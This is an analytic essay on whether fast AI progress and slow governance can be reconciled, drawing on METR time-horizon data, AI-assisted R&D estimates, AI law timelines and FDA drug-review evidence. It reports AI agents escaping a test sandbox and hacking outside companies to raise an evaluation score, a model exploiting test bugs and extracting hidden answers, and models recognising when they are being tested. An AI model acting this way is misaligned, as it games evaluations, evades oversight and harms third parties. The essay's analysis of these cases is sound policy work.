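# Whether fast AI progress and slow governance can be managed together

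## Capability growth, governance lag and the question of a trade-off

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities within months, while the laws, regulators and standards that govern them usually take years to change. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about whether a society must develop AI more slowly in order to be cautious about it. Some hold that it must. Others think speed and caution are compatible if institutions respond faster, defences are in place earlier, or developers control how quickly the most advanced systems improve. The dispute draws on an older literature about law and technology. It became a pressing policy issue in 2026, when executives and staff of leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow their own work.

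### Capability, governance and the lag between them

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working software or finding a security flaw. Capabilities advance at different rates. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the leading systems as "jagged" because they do well at some hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler. Any single figure for the speed of AI progress therefore combines many abilities, some of which matter far more to a regulator than others. Fast growth also differs from capability acceleration, in which the rate of improvement itself increases. An ability that doubles every six months, year after year, grows very fast without accelerating in this sense.

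Governance covers the laws, regulators, technical standards, company rules and agreements between states that constrain how people build and use AI systems. Some of it is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and similar measures that no court enforces directly, as the law professor Gary Marchant explains in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021).

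Governance lag is the time between a capability change that matters and an adequate institutional response to it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as adequate. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) writes about robots and other machines that run on AI models, and counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count. The test is still lenient, since a regulator that has only opened a review has not yet protected anyone. Liu also warns that an authority may react quickly to every deployment it can see and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of their deployments.

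Governance lag has five stages, and delay can occur at each. The first is noticing the change. Liu describes a warehouse where mobile robots take over the carrying while people still pick and pack. Employment statistics show the same people in the same jobs, so an official who relies on them will miss the change. With AI models, detection can fail even before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

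Authorities must then gather evidence about how serious the change is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Eliminating the lag is therefore not ideal if it produces rules that miss the danger.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the US Congress can take several years to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he grants that there are often good reasons for this slowness, because governments hold serious powers and should not use them hastily.

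Once a rule is agreed, it still has to take effect and be enforced. The European Union's AI Act, as amended in 2026, applies generally from 2 August of that year, but Liu reports that its core sections on high-risk systems start only in December 2027 for one class of system and August 2028 for another. On enforcement, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

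Liu divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lag. The first two largely overlap with the five stages. The third adds the wait until support reaches the workers or regions that lose out, which can persist even where officials have seen the problem clearly.

How far a response falls behind depends on both the length of the lag and how fast the technology improves. Suppose that some measured ability doubles every *d* months and that a response takes *L* months. By the time the response arrives, the ability has doubled *L*/*d* times. With a six-month doubling time and a two-year lag (both numbers invented for illustration), that makes four doublings, so the new rule applies to systems sixteen times as capable, on that measure, as the ones that prompted it. If the doubling time falls to three months, the gap widens to a factor of 256, even though legislators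 work as fast as before. A doubled score does not necessarily mean a doubled danger, so this arithmetic shows the direction of the effect but reveals little about its size.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules meant to govern it. They described the problem well before the current generation of AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected work from the Pacing Project, which they had conceived at Arizona State University. They had nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and computing in mind.

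Marchant (2011) argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is speeding up while the law, if anything, is slowing down. Marchant describes gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and courts moving at a glacial pace, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

Marchant's example of an obsolete rule comes from American air-pollution law. Congress tied its requirements for attaining the ozone standard to the standard then in force and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Any real update would make the attainment requirements absurd if officials kept enforcing them unchanged. Anyone who had considered how the science was likely to advance could have foreseen this. The problem was more that Congress wrote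 the requirements as if the standard would never change than that legislators were slow. Nanotechnology illustrates the absence of rules. In 2021 Marchant recalled that some people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only binding law would do, yet the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

Writers on AI have since broadened the term. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, records a discussion in which Lan Xue of Tsinghua University said slow governance was probably the greatest obstacle to effective policy. Other participants applied the idea to safety research, which they thought was falling behind capability, and to technical standards, one of which had taken four to five years to develop. These delays call for different remedies. A legislature that has the votes can pass a law within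 a week to require safety tests, but the law will achieve little if no researcher has yet devised a test that works.

### Three questions that debates run together

People who argue about the pacing problem are often answering different questions: whether governance is behind, whether it can catch up, and whether catching up requires slower technological progress.

Whether governance is behind depends partly on when the lag is measured from. Almost every institution is late if the starting point is a laboratory's first demonstration of an ability, but the lag may be much shorter if it is measured from when the ability begins to change how people work or what criminals can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capability does.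 That view favours the later starting point. Amodei measures against capability itself, and worried in June 2026 that even the newest policy steps were at least a year behind it. The lack of a special AI statute does not prove a lag either, because older laws on machinery, competition or employment may already cover part of the harm.

The philosopher Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, considers whether governance will inevitably lag behind technology and people should learn to live with the gap. Askland rejects this view because failure would cause substantial harm. That is a reason to try to close the gap, but it is hardly evidence that the attempt will succeed.

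The question of a trade-off is whether technology itself should slow down. Marchant's remedies in 2011, which included quicker rule-making, specialised courts and laws that expire after a set period, changed the law but not the pace of invention. Writing about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must also slow the advance of capability so that prevention has time to keep up. Both writers think that oversight has fallen behind, but they differ over the remedy, and an example of a law that came too late cannot show which remedy is right.

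### One line or two variables

Much of the public argument assumes a trade-off between speed and caution. Amodei states the usual version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that every new product poses a dilemma between innovation and safety, because regulation makes harm less likely but can also reduce the product's benefits and discourage invention. A government that takes this view chooses a balance between the two, expecting any safeguard to slow development and any gain in speed to reduce safety. The view has a basis in everyday practice, since testing takes engineers' time and a company that waits for the results releases its product later.

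The rival picture has two variables. Capability growth depends on factors such as computing power, research talent and investment. The response of governance depends on expert staff, legal powers, access to information and legislative procedures. In the notation above, *d* and *L* have different causes, and a society might act on either. This picture also includes a case that the single line leaves out, in which technology slows down but institutions remain just as slow, so the delay achieves little. Amodei raises a version of this worry about the 2023 calls to pause AI. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since on this view the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

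Which picture is correct is an empirical question, because two variables can be so closely linked that they behave as one. If regulators can learn what they need to know about a model only by holding it back, then every measure that shortens *L* lengthens *d*, and the single line describes the choice correctly. But if hiring more technical staff lets an agency reach a decision sooner without delaying any developer, *L* falls while *d* stays the same, and the single line omits an available option. Both kinds of measure may well exist, in which case the answer would depend on the measure.

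Kapoor and colleagues also use two axes instead of one, but they chart opinions rather than rates of change. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. The chart cannot establish whether *L* and *d* move separately, but it can represent people who expect AI to change a great deal and still put their main effort into reforming institutions.

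Those who accept the two-variable picture have three main levers. Faster governance shortens the lag by cutting the time institutions need at one or more of the five stages. Putting protective technology first means having defences ready before the capabilities they must contain. Pacing capability means deliberately controlling how fast developers advance the frontier (the most capable models of the time) without halting the work.

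### Recursive self-improvement and the urgency of 2026

The idea of pacing AI development drew new attention because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. That work is largely writing code and designing, running and interpreting experiments. When a model takes over part of it, the next model can arrive sooner and, if it is a better researcher, take over a larger part. Progress need not keep accelerating, because experiments still require scarce computing power and tasks left to people can delay the rest.

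Usage of the term varies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves it for the end of the trend, a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic added that AI had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable. By September, Amodei was using the term for the loop already under way. The wider sense is more useful for questions of pace, because the doubling time can fall long before any system works alone.

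On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The following week, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that employees of the leading companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked for an option to buy time, and its signatories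 conceded that the world did not yet have the technical or governance tools to use one. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

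## How fast capability and governance have moved since 2021

Outsiders can partly check Amodei's claim that AI progress sped up in the summer of 2026, because two research groups track the abilities of leading models. The dates of new laws give a comparable record for governance.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure of capability appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the Berkeley non-profit updates as it tests new models. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

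p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter time horizon from the same curve. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) had a horizon of about 17.4 hours at 50 per cent success and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, two months older, had a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. This difference helps explain why Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, although METR's headline figures were already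 several hours.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), using longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon, the length of task a model can finish, was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at under four minutes.

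The measure has become less reliable as models improve. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

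The main weakness, though, is the choice of tasks. Most are self-contained and have answers that software can score, which is true of little paid work. In November, METR added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

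Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same criticism using company data. At 80 per cent success, the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, a regulator who took "one working week" to mean a week of any office job would badly overestimate current systems.

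### Fast growth or acceleration

Progress is accelerating if the doubling time shrinks. In the figures METR published in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. New tasks account for some of the change, but the doubling time also shrinks on METR's older tasks, to 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. By October, according to Metavert, METR's data put the figure for models since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies inside that interval. METR's data therefore give much stronger support for a drop in the doubling time from more than six months to about four, around 2023 or 2024, than for a further drop in 2026.

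Even the earlier acceleration may be partly an artefact of measuring tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

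The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached an hour in February 2025. The doubling time seems to shorten over the same period, but the pace held up afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, about 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. This comparison is inconclusive because it rests on two models with wide margins of error, but it suggests that the easy stretch does not explain the whole change.

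Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested whether capability progress had accelerated. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four capability measures and compared how well the curves predicted data held back from the fit. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

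One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Like an IQ score, it has the weakness that the statistical model sets the size of a point, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The other two were an index of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon. All three rely on much the same models and on tasks with checkable answers, which developers find easiest to train for, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Growth might also have sped up only once, when reasoning models arrived, and then held steady at the faster rate.

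### How far AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on Amodei's explanation, that AI now helps to build AI, comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

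The central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The 1.4 estimate may be more relevant to a government that has to deal with the whole industry.

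The share of the speed-up due to AI is even less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80 per cent estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

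If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have speeded up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra is a METR employee who took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose that algorithms contribute *a* to yearly growth and compute contributes *c*, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms, by a factor *x*. Doubling the total requires

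ax + c = 2(a + c), and hence x = 2 + c/a.

If *c* is between half of *a* and all of *a*, Cotra estimates that *x* is between 2.5 and 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, and AI has to multiply labour by *x* squared, or roughly 4 to 9. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on about 10, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

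The agreement is suggestive, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed square root. If labour counted for 70 per cent of discovery and compute for 30 per cent, the same calculation would give about 3 to 5. Staff reports record how much faster people believe they are working.

These uncertainties already affect governance, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the effect below that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from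 the models of mid-July was low, but concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. A rule that takes effect at a factor of two is hard to apply when competent analysts can put the factor anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies track benchmark scores and, among other things, how researchers divide their time, how spending is split between computing and people, and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. They propose that governments collect some of this data confidentially. They also warn that human institutions may not speed up when AI research does.

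### From proposal to force

The table counts the months from the formal proposal of each law to the date when its duties apply.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties apply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
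| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | at most 24 |
| US Congress, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | pending | none yet | 14 so far |

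The three state laws are narrow and closely related. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

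California's 12 months become 23, about as long as New York took, if the count starts with SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill from the same senator. That bill dates from February 2024, and the governor vetoed it in September of that year. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deployment. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

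The European figures combine two kinds of delay. Drafting and negotiation took three years, and some of that time improved the law. The 2021 proposal classified AI by its uses and contained little on general-purpose models, so legislators added separate duties for those models during negotiations. A law passed within a year would have left them out. The second delay has a different origin. After passing the law, legislators chose to postpone its high-risk duties, by 16 months for one class and 12 for the other. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, connect the European Commission's wider push for deregulation with intensifying geopolitical competition.

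### Nineteen days in June 2026

Governments can also move quickly. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

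The department could act so fast because Congress had already given it the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it didn't need new legislation in 2026. By Liu's test the response was substantive, since it changed an enforceable obligation, but it is much harder to say whether it was adequate.

The speed made governance less predictable. SB 53 specifies what a company must publish and by when. The June order said that access was voluntary and licences unnecessary, and a company reading it could not have inferred that a different legal instrument might take its best products off the market. Customers who had built services on the two models had no better warning.

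It also reduced openness. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials were still withholding information about how the framework worked. An agency could publish its criteria for withdrawing and restoring a model without revealing the details of a dangerous ability, which it may have good reason to keep secret. Without those criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the nineteen days reduced any danger, and other regulators can learn little from the episode.

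### What a panel of European experts expected

In spring 2024, before any of the American measures existed, Ojanen and colleagues asked European specialists whether governments would keep up. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements about policy, whereas a conventional Delphi seeks consensus. They invited 203 people. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, and some answered both, so 29 people took part in all. The first-round panel consisted of eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry.

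One item stated that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. The study reports that 81 per cent of respondents (18 of 22) considered this likely or very likely. The other four were neutral. Most of the panel (86 per cent) also called this undesirable.

The comments varied more than the scores. One respondent wrote that democratic decisions are slow because they have to include every group in society, and suggested quicker methods such as supervised trials. Another called the idea that regulation necessarily lags behind innovation an old argument and "not universally true". In this respondent's view, the EU's data protection law and the AI Act are technology-neutral and set values that new technologies must conform to. This is a good answer to the claim that old laws become irrelevant, but a weaker one to the claim that authorities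 are late, because somebody still has to apply a neutral rule to a new product, and several panel members criticised the European Commission for enforcing the data protection law weakly.

The 81 per cent is weak evidence about the future. About one in nine of those invited answered the first round, and people who expect trouble may be more likely to respond. In a conventional Delphi study, the panel would have been asked to reconsider the item in the second round. The researchers did not do this, so the figure records first opinions. The item also did not define "keep up". The second round was perhaps more informative, because the researchers asked what would keep regulation up to date. In that round, 84 per cent rated sufficient resources for the enforcing authorities as important, compared with 61 per cent for technology-neutral definitions. The panel saw the lag as something that staff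 and money could change.

### How widely the lag varies

Among the statutes, the time from proposal to first binding duty ranges from 12 months for SB 53 to 45 months for the AI Act. The AI Act's last duties take effect 87 months after its proposal, about seven times as long as SB 53 took to impose its first. The June episode, from withdrawal to restoration, took less than a hundredth of those 87 months.

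These differences matter to a regulator because they change the number of doublings, *L*/*d*. At METR's 129 days per doubling, the time horizon grows by roughly a tenth in nineteen days, about sevenfold during the 12 months of SB 53, and 36-fold during the 22 months of the RAISE Act. For the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the long-run rate of 196 days is fairer because the count begins in 2021. At that rate there are eight doublings, or about 250-fold growth.

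These measures moved at different speeds partly because they require different things. SB 53, the quickest of the statutes, mainly requires a handful of companies to disclose what they do. The slowest parts of the AI Act regulate systems for hiring, credit and medical devices in 27 countries, and they depend on technical standards that engineers have to write first.

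## When caution costs speed and when it does not

The American state laws mostly ask developers for documents, and a company can write documents while it trains its next model. The Commerce Department's action of June 2026, by contrast, kept two finished models off the market for nineteen days. Both kinds of measure added some caution, but only the withdrawal plainly cost speed. Economists describe such differences with a possibility frontier, the boundary between the combinations of two goods that people can attain and those that they cannot. (The term has nothing to do with the frontier of AI capability.)

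### Speed and safety on a possibility frontier

Let *v* be the speed of development, such as the yearly growth of some measured ability, and *s* the level of safety, such as the probability of a year without a catastrophe. A society can reach only some pairs (*v*, *s*) with its current knowledge, staff, money and institutions. A pair is on the possibility frontier if no other attainable pair is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Let S(*v*) be the highest safety attainable at speed *v*.

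A society on this curve faces a strict trade-off because it can gain safety only by slowing down. The slope of the curve shows how much safety it gains for each unit of speed it gives up. A society below the curve has slack equal to S(*v*) − *s*, so it can gain that much safety without slowing down. Investing in better tests, more inspectors or new defences can also raise the whole curve.

Suppose the best attainable safety at speed *v* is S(*v*) = 1 − 0.01*v*², using invented numbers. A developer running at speed 2 with a safety of 90 per cent can then reach 96 per cent without slowing down, but to reach 99 per cent it must slow to speed 1. Now suppose research halves the risk at every speed. The developer can stay at speed 2 with a safety of 98 per cent, or it can keep safety at 96 per cent and go about 40 per cent faster. The curve does not determine which it will choose, and a company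 under pressure from rivals may well use the whole gain to go faster, in which case the research will not have improved safety.

Nobody knows the real trade-off between speed and safety for AI, and more speed need not always mean less safety. In some models that add up risk over the whole period instead of a single year, going faster is safer at some speeds. Investment also uses money and talent, so a society that avoids trading speed for caution usually has to give up something else.

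### Three ways to deny a trade-off

People who say there is no trade-off between caution and speed may mean that developers can be more cautious today without slowing down, that investment can make more of both possible, or that caution now will later save at least as much time as it takes. These claims need different evidence.

The claim about slack concerns the present, and a critic can refute it by showing that every safeguard still available would delay something. The claim about investment depends on timing, because better methods help only if they arrive before the capabilities that require them. Amodei in effect stopped relying on this claim when he called for slower development. The claim about later speed is that caution slows progress now but increases total progress over, say, twenty years.

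Advocates easily slide from claiming that some safeguards don't slow development to claiming that safeguards in general don't. A company that fixes a careless security hole in an afternoon has shown that it had room to improve safety with little delay, but the next safeguard may take its best engineers six months. Other industries have faced the same choices for longer than AI developers, and drug regulation has the best data.

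### Drug review under user fees

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limits on its drug decisions. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which used the money to hire staff and accepted deadlines for its decisions. It now has six months to decide on drugs of special therapeutic importance and, since 1997, has had ten months for most others.

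The act therefore combined two measures with different effects. Extra reviewers raise the possibility frontier, while a deadline moves the agency along it towards speed. An evaluation of the act as a whole measures their combined effect.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the act and that later left the market for safety reasons. They put the loss at about 56,000 life-years, which NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* describes as an extreme upper bound. It is extreme because it attributes to the act all the harm those drugs did, as if none of them would have reached patients under the old system. Even the lowest estimate of life-years saved is more than twice this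 upper bound on life-years lost.

The upper bound is less reliable than it looks, however, because it counts only deaths that patients, doctors and manufacturers chose to report to the FDA, and most harm is never reported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which reached the market in 1999 and left it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, this method yields 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared members of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers. Scaled up nationwide, their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease, and they assumed that 44 per cent of these were fatal. Even the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At the 16.2 years per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, one drug cost about 627,000 life-years, twice their highest estimate of the life-years the act had saved.

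Sandra Kweder of the FDA objected that these deaths were the output of a model built on assumptions, not real deaths. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. But the drug did its damage over five years on the market, so a regulator that had detected the problem in the second year would have prevented much of the harm without delaying any drug's approval. Much of the loss may therefore have come from weak monitoring after approval, and better monitoring would have cost money but slowed approvals very little.

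*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined the effect of deadlines more directly. According to the trade magazine MM+M, it found that since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that 14 per cent of these later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 other drugs. At the lower rate, about three of the 97 would have had serious safety problems, instead of about fourteen. Vioxx was one of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

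The FDA rejected the finding, saying that its records of approval times differed from those in the study, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, insisted that the agency did not approve drugs before it was ready. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them.

Selection could also explain the result. Reviewers may decide the easy applications early and leave the doubtful ones until the end, and doubtful drugs would cause more trouble under any timetable. A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), covered more years and matched late approvals with comparable drugs. It again linked approvals just before the deadline with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. One possible explanation, based on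 records of the FDA's advisory committees, is that a looming deadline cuts short the last stage of a review, which settles the label and the plan for managing risks. Even so, the researchers allowed that deadlines might do more good than harm if they saved enough time.

Dates with no legal force provide the best answer to the worry about selection. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times have more adverse effects, including deaths, and the pattern is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. How difficult a drug is to assess does not depend on the calendar, although officials may still choose which files to clear before a holiday. Since nobody needs to decide before Christmas, a regulator could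 avoid this damage by letting the hardest files wait until January. That would delay a minority of drugs by a few weeks, which is very little compared with a general return to slow review.

MM+M also reported the remedy that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had in mind: with more staff and looser deadlines, the agency might stay quick without losing safety. Their data are compatible with the claim that investment can ease the trade-off between speed and safety, but they do not test it, because the act introduced the extra staff and the deadlines together.

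Slower review does not always make patients safer. Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out that patients waiting for an approval often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, some of them unsafe or useless. In those cases, delay means both slower access and less safety, and an evaluation that counts only approved drugs will miss the harm.

### Covid-19 vaccines and factories built at risk

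Vaccine trials normally run in sequence. A company tests the dose and basic safety on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and pauses after each phase to study the results and decide whether to pay for the next. It builds large-scale production once it is fairly sure it will have a vaccine to sell.

In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech ran the phases as one continuous trial with about 43,500 volunteers. The FDA authorised their vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The final phase was as large as in an ordinary programme, and the FDA still required half the volunteers to be observed for at least two months after their last dose. A company would otherwise have spent most of the time saved waiting.

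The authorisation did mean giving up long follow-up. But a slower trial would probably also have missed the rare clotting disorder that doctors later linked to the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. If a side effect strikes one recipient in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 21,700 people has only about a 20 per cent chance of including even one case, however long the company pauses between phases. Only use by millions of people could reveal such an effect, which is again an argument for monitoring after release.

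Building factories before the results were in bought time with money. Let a factory cost *K*, let the vaccine succeed with probability *q*, and suppose that building early brings it forward by *m* months, each worth *B* to society. If the vaccine works, somebody would have had to pay *K* anyway. The money is wasted only if it fails, so early building pays when

qmB > (1 − q)K.

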